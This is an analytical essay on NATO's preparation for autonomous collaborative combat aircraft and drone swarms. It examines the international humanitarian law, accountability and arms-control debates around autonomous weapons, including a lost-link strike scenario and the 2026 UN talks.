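Anderson, a US Air Force colonel and F-16 instructor at the JAPCC, thinks autonomous collaborative platforms (ACPs) are coming and that NATO has not prepared for them. In early 2025 the US Air Force hoped to buy up to 1,000 collaborative combat aircraft, the armed kind of ACP. It had contracted Anduril and General Atomics to build competing prototypes. It planned to spend $9 billion on future designs by 2029 and to have a first usable capability by 2030. Two European efforts were only beginning, one involving Britain, Italy and Japan and the other France, Germany and Spain. The US Navy started design work on wingmen for its carriers in September 2025, according to Aerospace America. Most of the work made public since then has been demonstrations, so the 2030 goal is still a plan, and NATO as a whole is further behind. The JAPCC's white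 paper *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (July 2026) placed the alliance at the beginning of its "ACP journey".

The white paper takes up much of what Anderson asked for, though it commits nobody to buying anything. Anderson wanted four things.

**Analysis of NATO's own needs.** Most existing studies are about a war in the Pacific. Anderson wanted wargames and simulations of places such as Kaliningrad, where Russia has dense air defences, and the Arctic. He also wanted NATO to compare ACPs with hypersonic weapons, cruise missiles and one-way attack drones, because all of them will compete for the same money. The JAPCC covers similar places in short fictional scenes, where ACPs break through Kaliningrad's defences, watch the North Atlantic and film a Russian ship cutting undersea cables. The ACPs always succeed, and the scenes include no estimate of how many aircraft would be lost. The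 roadmap calls for ACPs' usefulness to be validated later, but drops the explicit comparison with missiles and cheaper drones. This is a pity, because that comparison was the part of Anderson's proposal most likely to show that NATO should buy something else.

**Designs that work together.** Anderson's highest priority was a common communication architecture for headquarters, crewed fighters and ACPs. The model was the F-35, which 14 NATO members are buying with common security rules and logistics. The model is imperfect because countries that buy the same aircraft get much of their compatibility from the manufacturer. The JAPCC adopts Anderson's aim and also wants modular aircraft with open standards, so that one country could supply the airframe, another the software and a third the sensors, and any ally could service the result. This would spread the work and avoid dependence on one company,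 but the standards would have to be much stricter than for aircraft that only exchange messages.

**Faster development.** NATO sets its requirements in a four-year planning cycle, and Anderson feared that other countries would already have ACPs by the time NATO had defined its needs. Anderson proposed teams of 10 to 15 operators, engineers and procurement experts. Each team would have the money and authority to produce a prototype in one or two years. The JAPCC also wants faster procurement and adds digital testbeds, but it drops the teams and sets no deadlines. In its Kaliningrad scene, NATO has the necessary ACPs because it foresaw the danger and invested in time through its Defence Planning Process, which Anderson considered too slow.

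**Ethical and legal foundations.** Anderson proposed turning rules of engagement into parameters that engineers can test, such as zones the aircraft may not attack, lists of sensitive targets and limits on collateral damage. Anderson also wrote that NATO must prepare for warfare with no human in the loop. The JAPCC asks instead for "meaningful human control" suited to the mission when lethal force is used, and for clear rules on who may authorise autonomous action. The JAPCC's wording is more reassuring than Anderson's but harder to test, because "meaningful" must first be defined.

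The white paper's main addition is its material on the crew, which Anderson hardly discusses. The JAPCC wants operators to train for the mental load of directing machines, qualify for particular roles, and have software whose behaviour they can understand. The paper also covers supplies, repairs and launching without runways, and suggests deploying ACPs visibly to deter an opponent. On Ichaso's question, the JAPCC firmly holds that ACPs should enrich existing forces, not replace them.

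### Attacking in numbers

Massed drones exploit air defences' limited supply of missiles. *Breaking Integrated Air Defence with Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms* (Filbert, 2016) describes drones that carry jammers instead of bombs. Filbert thought that American forces relied too heavily on long-range missiles and expensive strike aircraft to get past modern air defences. A swarm of small drones could disrupt the radars first, so that other aircraft could follow. The precedent was the opening of the 1991 Gulf War, when American helicopters knocked out Iraqi early-warning radars and bombers flew through the gap.

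Filbert described a one-year American project to write a concept for using such swarms. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory simulated the equivalent of hundreds of swarm flights against networked air defences, and the team revised the concept between three rounds of tests. The article appeared as the project was ending and contains no results. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, says the project did produce its concept. But simulated flights can't establish that small drones would reach a real radar with enough power to jam it.

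It was also unclear what would count as a swarm. Haider and Schmidt (2022), in *Defining the Swarm*, found no official NATO definition and explained that swarms are hard to define because different people need the definition for different purposes. A developer cares about how the software coordinates the vehicles, and a commander about what they can do and how to control them. A defender sees only a group of objects approaching together and can't tell whether they share an intelligence or follow a script. Haider and Schmidt therefore based their definition on what an observer can see: "a formation of multiple entities, which display coordinated behaviour towards an objective". It sets no minimum number above one and doesn't specify the distance between vehicles, the degree of autonomy or the amount of human control. More specific terms, such as "autonomous swarm", could cover those later.

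This definition suits a defender, who should assume the worst, but it is less useful to a buyer because two drones flying pre-programmed routes to the same bridge would qualify as a swarm. NATO's working group on uncrewed aircraft aimed to agree on a proposal by autumn 2022, but no official definition seems to have followed. The glossary of the JAPCC's 2026 roadmap defines "attritable" and "expendable" but not "swarm". DSIAC's *Defining Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) Swarms* notes that usage in the US Defense Department is also unsettled.

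The distinction between a swarm and a crowd matters because a large group of aircraft can get past defences even without coordinating. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 aircraft attack a site with 16 interceptor missiles. If the defenders fire each missile at a different aircraft and hit 80% of the time, they shoot down 16 × 0.8 = 12.8 aircraft on average, and about 27 get through, whether or not the aircraft coordinate. Jamming of the kind Filbert proposed would make the missiles miss more often. If they hit only 40% of the time, about 34 aircraft would get through.

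Coordination helps the surviving aircraft destroy more targets. Suppose the site has ten radars, the missiles again hit 80% of the time, and each aircraft that gets through has an even chance of destroying the radar it attacks. If planners assign four aircraft to each radar before take-off, the attack destroys about eight radars on average, because some aircraft strike radars that are already destroyed while other radars survive every attack. If the surviving aircraft instead attack in turn, each choosing a radar that still works, they destroy nearly all ten. Without coordination, the attacker would need about 80 aircraft rather than 40 to do as well.

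Recent wars have provided more evidence about using drones in large numbers than about swarming. The Strategist's *Not just drones, but massed swarms of them. Defences can't cope* (2025) attributes the success of Russian and Iranian drone attacks to quantity, timing and cost rather than the quality of any single weapon. *Chinese drill against UAV swarm yields limited success*, by Kadidal, Pandey and Pardhi, describes an exercise in which the defenders needed both guns and missiles to destroy about a dozen commercial-type drones. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* finds that nobody has used true swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine, although Ukraine's 2025 strike on Russian bombers, with 117 partly autonomous drones, came close to being one. But RUSI also cites evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones are less efficient than smaller ones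 when they lack good planning software, which suggests that coordination becomes more valuable as numbers grow.

### Workload, lost links, cost and standards

A single operator can now control 100 drones, according to RUSI, although a 2007 study predicted a limit of five. Crew workload is still an open question, because that operator isn't also flying a helicopter. A ground team that sends 100 drones to chosen targets makes most of its decisions before launch, whereas a fighter pilot directing two ACPs has to make them during a battle. The American tests with two Valkyries per pilot are closer to what worried Rossetti.

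A crewed fighter copes better with lost communications because its pilot needs no link to fly or make decisions. An ACP close to a crewed aircraft has a shorter link to protect than one controlled from another continent, but an enemy can still jam that link. The JAPCC wants links that are hard to detect and aircraft that keep functioning when communications fail. Its roadmap does not specify what "functioning" should include. An ACP that loses contact could fly home, continue its reconnaissance or carry on with an attack, and each option leaves people with less control than the one before. According to RUSI, programming a drone to turn back or change course when it is jammed is not technically hard. A swarm also depends on links between its members. If the defenders in the example above jam those links, the aircraft fall back on their original assignments and destroy about eight radars instead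 of ten.

As a rough test, coordination in the same example is worth paying for only if 40 coordinating aircraft cost less than 80 simple ones. The sensors and secure radios that make a drone a good team member also make it more expensive, so an air force will hesitate to risk it. The JAPCC says that ACPs can provide "affordable mass" at lower cost than traditional aircraft, but gives no prices. It also wants a mixture of cheap and expensive types, which is sensible, though the savings depend on how many of the cheap ones NATO's members buy.

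Common standards matter most for teaming. NATO ratified the first edition of STANAG 4586 in 2004, yet Rossetti found in 2020 that members still bought drones nationally, with no obligation to use common hardware or software, and that the number of incompatible systems was growing. Anderson and the JAPCC were still asking for compatibility in 2025 and 2026. A Dutch pilot directing a German reconnaissance aircraft and an American armed one needs all three aircraft to use the same message format. A country launching its own swarm can use any radios, as long as it tells its allies when to stay clear.

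## Law, ethics and who answers for an autonomous weapon

An uncrewed aircraft that continues an attack after losing contact may follow its programming exactly and still break international humanitarian law. This law governs conduct in armed conflict, including whom and what a force may attack. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems in International Humanitarian Law*, Haider (2018) asked how it applies to autonomous weapons and concluded that such a weapon "may be perfectly legal".

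Haider argues that autonomous weapons aren't illegal as a class, because a legal prohibition applies only if lawmakers have stated it clearly, and no treaty deals with these weapons. General principles, including humanity and the public conscience, still cover them. Each weapon must satisfy the same rules as a piloted bomber, whether or not a person controls it directly. In 2012 Haider had insisted that a human authorise a machine's use of live ammunition beforehand. The two positions are compatible if the earlier one is about what armed forces ought to do and the later one is about what the law already forbids.

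*Future Unmanned System Technologies* (Haider and Catarrasi, 2016), a longer JAPCC white paper that preceded this article, reported a common understanding within NATO that lethal weapons should not have autonomous capabilities. It added that some air-defence guns, such as the American Phalanx, had almost reached that limit, because in automatic mode they fire at an incoming missile within seconds of detecting it. That understanding, if it ever existed, has not lasted, since US policy allows weapons that select and engage targets without further human input, provided people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment".

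### Four legal tests

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires states that have joined the protocol to review new weapons and determine whether the law prohibits their use. Haider describes this duty without citing the article. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020), from the Indian think tank IDSA, treats autonomous weapons as "new" weapons under Article 36. Reviewers ask whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering or severe, lasting damage to the environment, and whether a specific ban covers it, such as the ban on fragments that X-rays can't detect. An uncrewed aircraft with ordinary guided bombs passes this part of the review easily, because a bomb does the same damage whether a person or a machine releases it. The aircraft's behaviour is harder to review, and Haider wants reviewers to examine how the system might go wrong and to define an acceptable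 probability of error.

The principle of distinction obliges attackers to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones. Many fighters wear no uniform, so a machine would have to judge from people's behaviour whether they are taking part in hostilities, and Haider wants extensive testing to prove that it can. Haider thought it likely that technology would meet the law's requirements "in the not so distant future". So far this expectation has held better for objects than for people. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under supervision. But the German research institute GIGA (2026) finds that the systems used in Ukraine, Gaza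 and Sudan cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in complex urban areas.

Under the principle of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Haider argues that a machine might judge this better than a person, since it can instantly calculate blast, fragmentation and likely damage, as long as it has correctly identified everyone and everything in the target area. But this calculation covers only the expected harm. Somebody must also decide how much destroying the target is worth, which depends on the rest of the campaign, and there is no common unit for comparing military advantage with harm to civilians. Haider does not explain how a machine would make these judgements. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds, in an earlier version of its position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems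 and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), that the law requires human assessments specific to the context.

Attackers must also take all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce civilian harm. Haider extends this duty to a weapon's development and asks "how good is good enough?" For comparison, Haider cites the US Congress's limit for cluster munitions, a failure rate below 1%, but proposes no figure for autonomous weapons. A single figure wouldn't work because, as *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* points out, a weapon's reliability depends on where a force uses it.

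In an invented example, an aircraft's software recognises 95% of missile launchers and mistakes 1% of civilian lorries for launchers. In a desert with ten launchers and ten lorries, it would flag 9.5 launchers and 0.1 lorries on average, so about one flagged vehicle in 100 would be civilian. Around a port with ten launchers and 5,000 lorries, it would flag the same 9.5 launchers but 50 lorries, so more than four in five flagged vehicles would be civilian. A reviewer who approved the software for the desert would have learned very little about its use at the port.

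### A lost link and a crowded farmyard

An officer approves an attack on a missile launcher in an open field. Twenty minutes later, jamming cuts the aircraft's data link. The aircraft then finds the launcher in a farmyard, with a dozen civilians nearby.

The aircraft's bomb is lawful, but the weapon review covers the attack the aircraft is about to make only if the reviewers examined attacks without a link to an operator, rather than assuming that an operator would always be watching.

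Distinction is the easiest legal requirement to meet in this case. A missile launcher is a military target wherever it stands, and the aircraft isn't aiming at the civilians. The software has to reliably identify the vehicle as a launcher, which is the sort of task that testing can cover.

Proportionality is much harder, because the officer weighed the value of destroying the launcher against the harm of bombing an empty field. The software might estimate that the bomb would kill four people, but it has no information on whether the launcher is about to fire on a city or ran out of missiles that morning. Headquarters may have that information, but the aircraft can't get it.

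Article 57 of the protocol, on precautions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. The aircraft could circle until the civilians leave, use a smaller bomb or fly home. If its planners programmed it to hold fire whenever it has no link and detects civilians, it could comply without judging whether the harm would be excessive. The launcher might then kill people elsewhere. But attacking would be lawful only if a person had judged beforehand that destroying this launcher justified this much harm, and if that judgement still held.

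During the final drafting of a United Nations report in September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep two safeguards: only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters, and people can deactivate the system. If the aircraft attacks, it satisfies the first safeguard, because the officer approved the launcher as the target. This does not protect the civilians, because the change was in the target's surroundings. The second safeguard fails if the link is lost, unless the aircraft can stop itself.

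### Who answers for the deaths

If the aircraft kills the civilians, the operator, who had no way to intervene, is unlikely to be guilty of anything. Haider doubts that operators are liable even on systems such as Phalanx, where they may have too little time to check whether a threat is real before the gun fires.

The commander is a better candidate for liability. According to Haider, a commander who deployed a weapon knowing that it might act unlawfully would probably be liable, but one who relied on sound tests probably would not. This standard is narrower than the one in the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, under which commanders can also be liable for subordinates' crimes that they should have known about. Courts would have to stretch that rule to cover an autonomous aircraft, because it isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. Jamming is common in modern war, so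 a commander who never asked what the aircraft would do if it lost its link was careless.

Haider would blame an individual programmer only for deliberate errors. Software determines the machine's behaviour, but large teams write it, and Haider doubts that any one member could predict how all its parts interact. If the software learned from data, there may be no faulty line of code to find.

Haider does not discuss the manufacturer. A company that concealed bad test results could face prosecution or a claim for damages, but one that built what the government ordered would have a good defence, at least in American courts. He mentions states only as bodies that must review weapons and take precautions. Leaving out their liability is a serious omission, because a state is responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation. It can't avoid that responsibility by blaming the software,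 since its own officers launched the aircraft.

Suppose, however, that nobody was careless. The tests were sound, and no one could have foreseen that the software would mistake farm tools for rifles and the civilians for soldiers. The state may still have to pay compensation, but probably no individual has committed a war crime. The same would be true of a pilot who made a reasonable mistake, so this gap in accountability existed before autonomous weapons. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, argues that states need to rethink accountability for war crimes to keep such a gap from becoming inevitable.

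Autonomous weapons probably widen the accountability gap. A careless pilot can face a court martial, but with an autonomous aircraft, an engineer may have skipped a test and a planner may have left a setting unchanged, with neither doing enough wrong to be convicted. A state could reduce the problem by making one named officer sign for what the aircraft will do when it loses contact.

### The case that machines would obey the law better

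Haider argues that autonomous weapons can be lawful. Deptula (2023) goes further in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, arguing that they could make war more lawful. Deptula is a retired US Air Force lieutenant general. The Mitchell Institute, an American air-power think tank, republished the essay in 2024.

In 1998 and 1999 Deptula commanded the force that patrolled the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. Iraqi troops placed anti-aircraft weapons near legally protected sites, so he had aircraft attack the weapons with bombs that contained no explosive. He expects automation to improve accuracy further and allow more attacks with small or inert bombs. Software also doesn't get tired, hungry or vengeful, and an uncrewed aircraft can usually stay over a target longer than a crewed one, which allows more time to confirm the target.

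The strongest of these arguments is that the aircraft, with nobody on board to protect, could watch the farmyard for hours and hold its fire even if someone shot at it. The Iraqi example is weaker evidence, because a human commander thought of using inert bombs, and piloted aircraft can drop them too. Deptula also wants forces to attack faster, and a force in a hurry won't use the extra hours for checking. The essay's claim that autonomous weapons cannot be indiscriminate because they "can select targets" is wrong, since a weapon can select the wrong target every time.

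*Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative* objects to comparing people with machines at all, because many militaries mainly combine the two. Greater accuracy also doesn't help if the weapon precisely hits the wrong building, as press reports suggest happened at Minab.

### The case for limits

Deptula opposes bans, arguing that Russia and China would develop the weapons anyway. Alwardt (2021), a physicist who studies arms control in Hamburg, takes the opposite side in *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, a chapter in the JAPCC's book on countering drones. The chapter covers arms races and instability as well as legality. A weapon could pass all of Haider's tests and still make a crisis more dangerous. Alwardt points out that Cold War rivals also distrusted each other and still benefited from agreed limits.

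Those limits relied on counting tanks, aircraft and missiles. Counting works badly for drones because many of their parts are civilian and their abilities depend increasingly on software. An inspector can't see from the outside whether an aircraft will fire without approval, and states are unlikely to open their code to rivals. Alwardt would therefore regulate how forces use the weapons. Negotiators would consider four factors together: what the system can do, what its mission is, how complicated its surroundings are and how much control people have. A drone that has simple sensors and hunts enemies in a city without human supervision would be an obvious candidate for a ban.

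This seems better than counting drones, though it wouldn't remove the problem of verification. Investigators can establish that a strike hit a city, but they may never learn whether a person approved it.

Alwardt also suggests programming machines never to select or kill people by themselves. To carry out a lethal attack, a human would have to take full control of the aircraft, assess the situation and start the attack. Most proposals give the human only a veto, so an attack can go ahead because a tired operator did nothing. Under Alwardt's rule, the aircraft over the farmyard couldn't attack without its link. Alwardt concedes that nobody yet knows how to make such programming permanently secure and verifiable.

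The rule would also meet an ethical objection that Haider's 2018 article leaves unanswered. The objection is that a machine should not decide to kill, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier, because somebody ought to consider the life at stake and a machine can't. Deptula calls the concern legitimate and replies that designers can build in human oversight and that fewer people would die. Saving lives is a strong reason, but it doesn't address the claim that machines are unfit by nature to make this choice. A better reply is that artillery crews have long killed people they never saw. But those crews chose where to fire, so the objection still counts against a weapon that searches for people to attack.

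In a working paper for the UN talks, the Red Cross proposes roughly this limit (ICRC, 2026). It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. The launcher in the farmyard would remain a permitted target, so this rule alone wouldn't protect the people beside it.

### NATO's principles and the UN talks

In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. It kept them when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024. Governability includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, which an aircraft without a communications link would have to do itself. The principles partly fill a gap that Haider and Catarrasi identified in 2016, when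 NATO doctrine did not address these questions. But they are political commitments, and breaking them is not in itself a crime.

A 2024 study of British, American and Australian documents argued that military discussion of trustworthy AI draws attention away from whom armed forces use it against. The same criticism applies to NATO's principles, which, apart from lawfulness, would suit a payroll system as well as a weapon. Reliability also protects civilians, but whether an operator trusts the aircraft matters little to people on the ground.

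Governments have discussed binding rules since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. The talks were partly about what "meaningful human control" means, and in 2021 Alwardt found no workable concept of it. The philosopher Seumas Miller counts the unpredictability of autonomous weapons among their main ethical problems, since people can hardly control a weapon whose behaviour they can't foresee.

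A group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) spent three years working on a text. Its draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), covered systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, even if a person had set the target parameters. The aircraft over the farmyard would probably fit this description. The group's final report, adopted on 4 September 2026, calls for "control and human judgment", although Human Rights Watch had wanted the word "human" applied to both nouns.

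States read even this phrase differently. Turkey, a NATO member, stated for the record at a United Nations session that it creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control, and Austria complained of important last-minute deletions, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis of the report by international lawyers, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?". Campaigners still saw some value in the result, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

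Those negotiations did not begin. When the treaty's parties met in November, about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Reuters report *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the meeting's final night from the viewpoint of a campaign group that wanted a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 in the morning, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the other phrase had been removed. States will now try to elaborate an "instrument" by 2028 but have not committed to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

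Regulation has therefore been neither easy nor fast, as Alwardt expected. Haider's description of the law also remains accurate, since no treaty rule specifically covers autonomous weapons and each state still judges its own weapons by the general principles.
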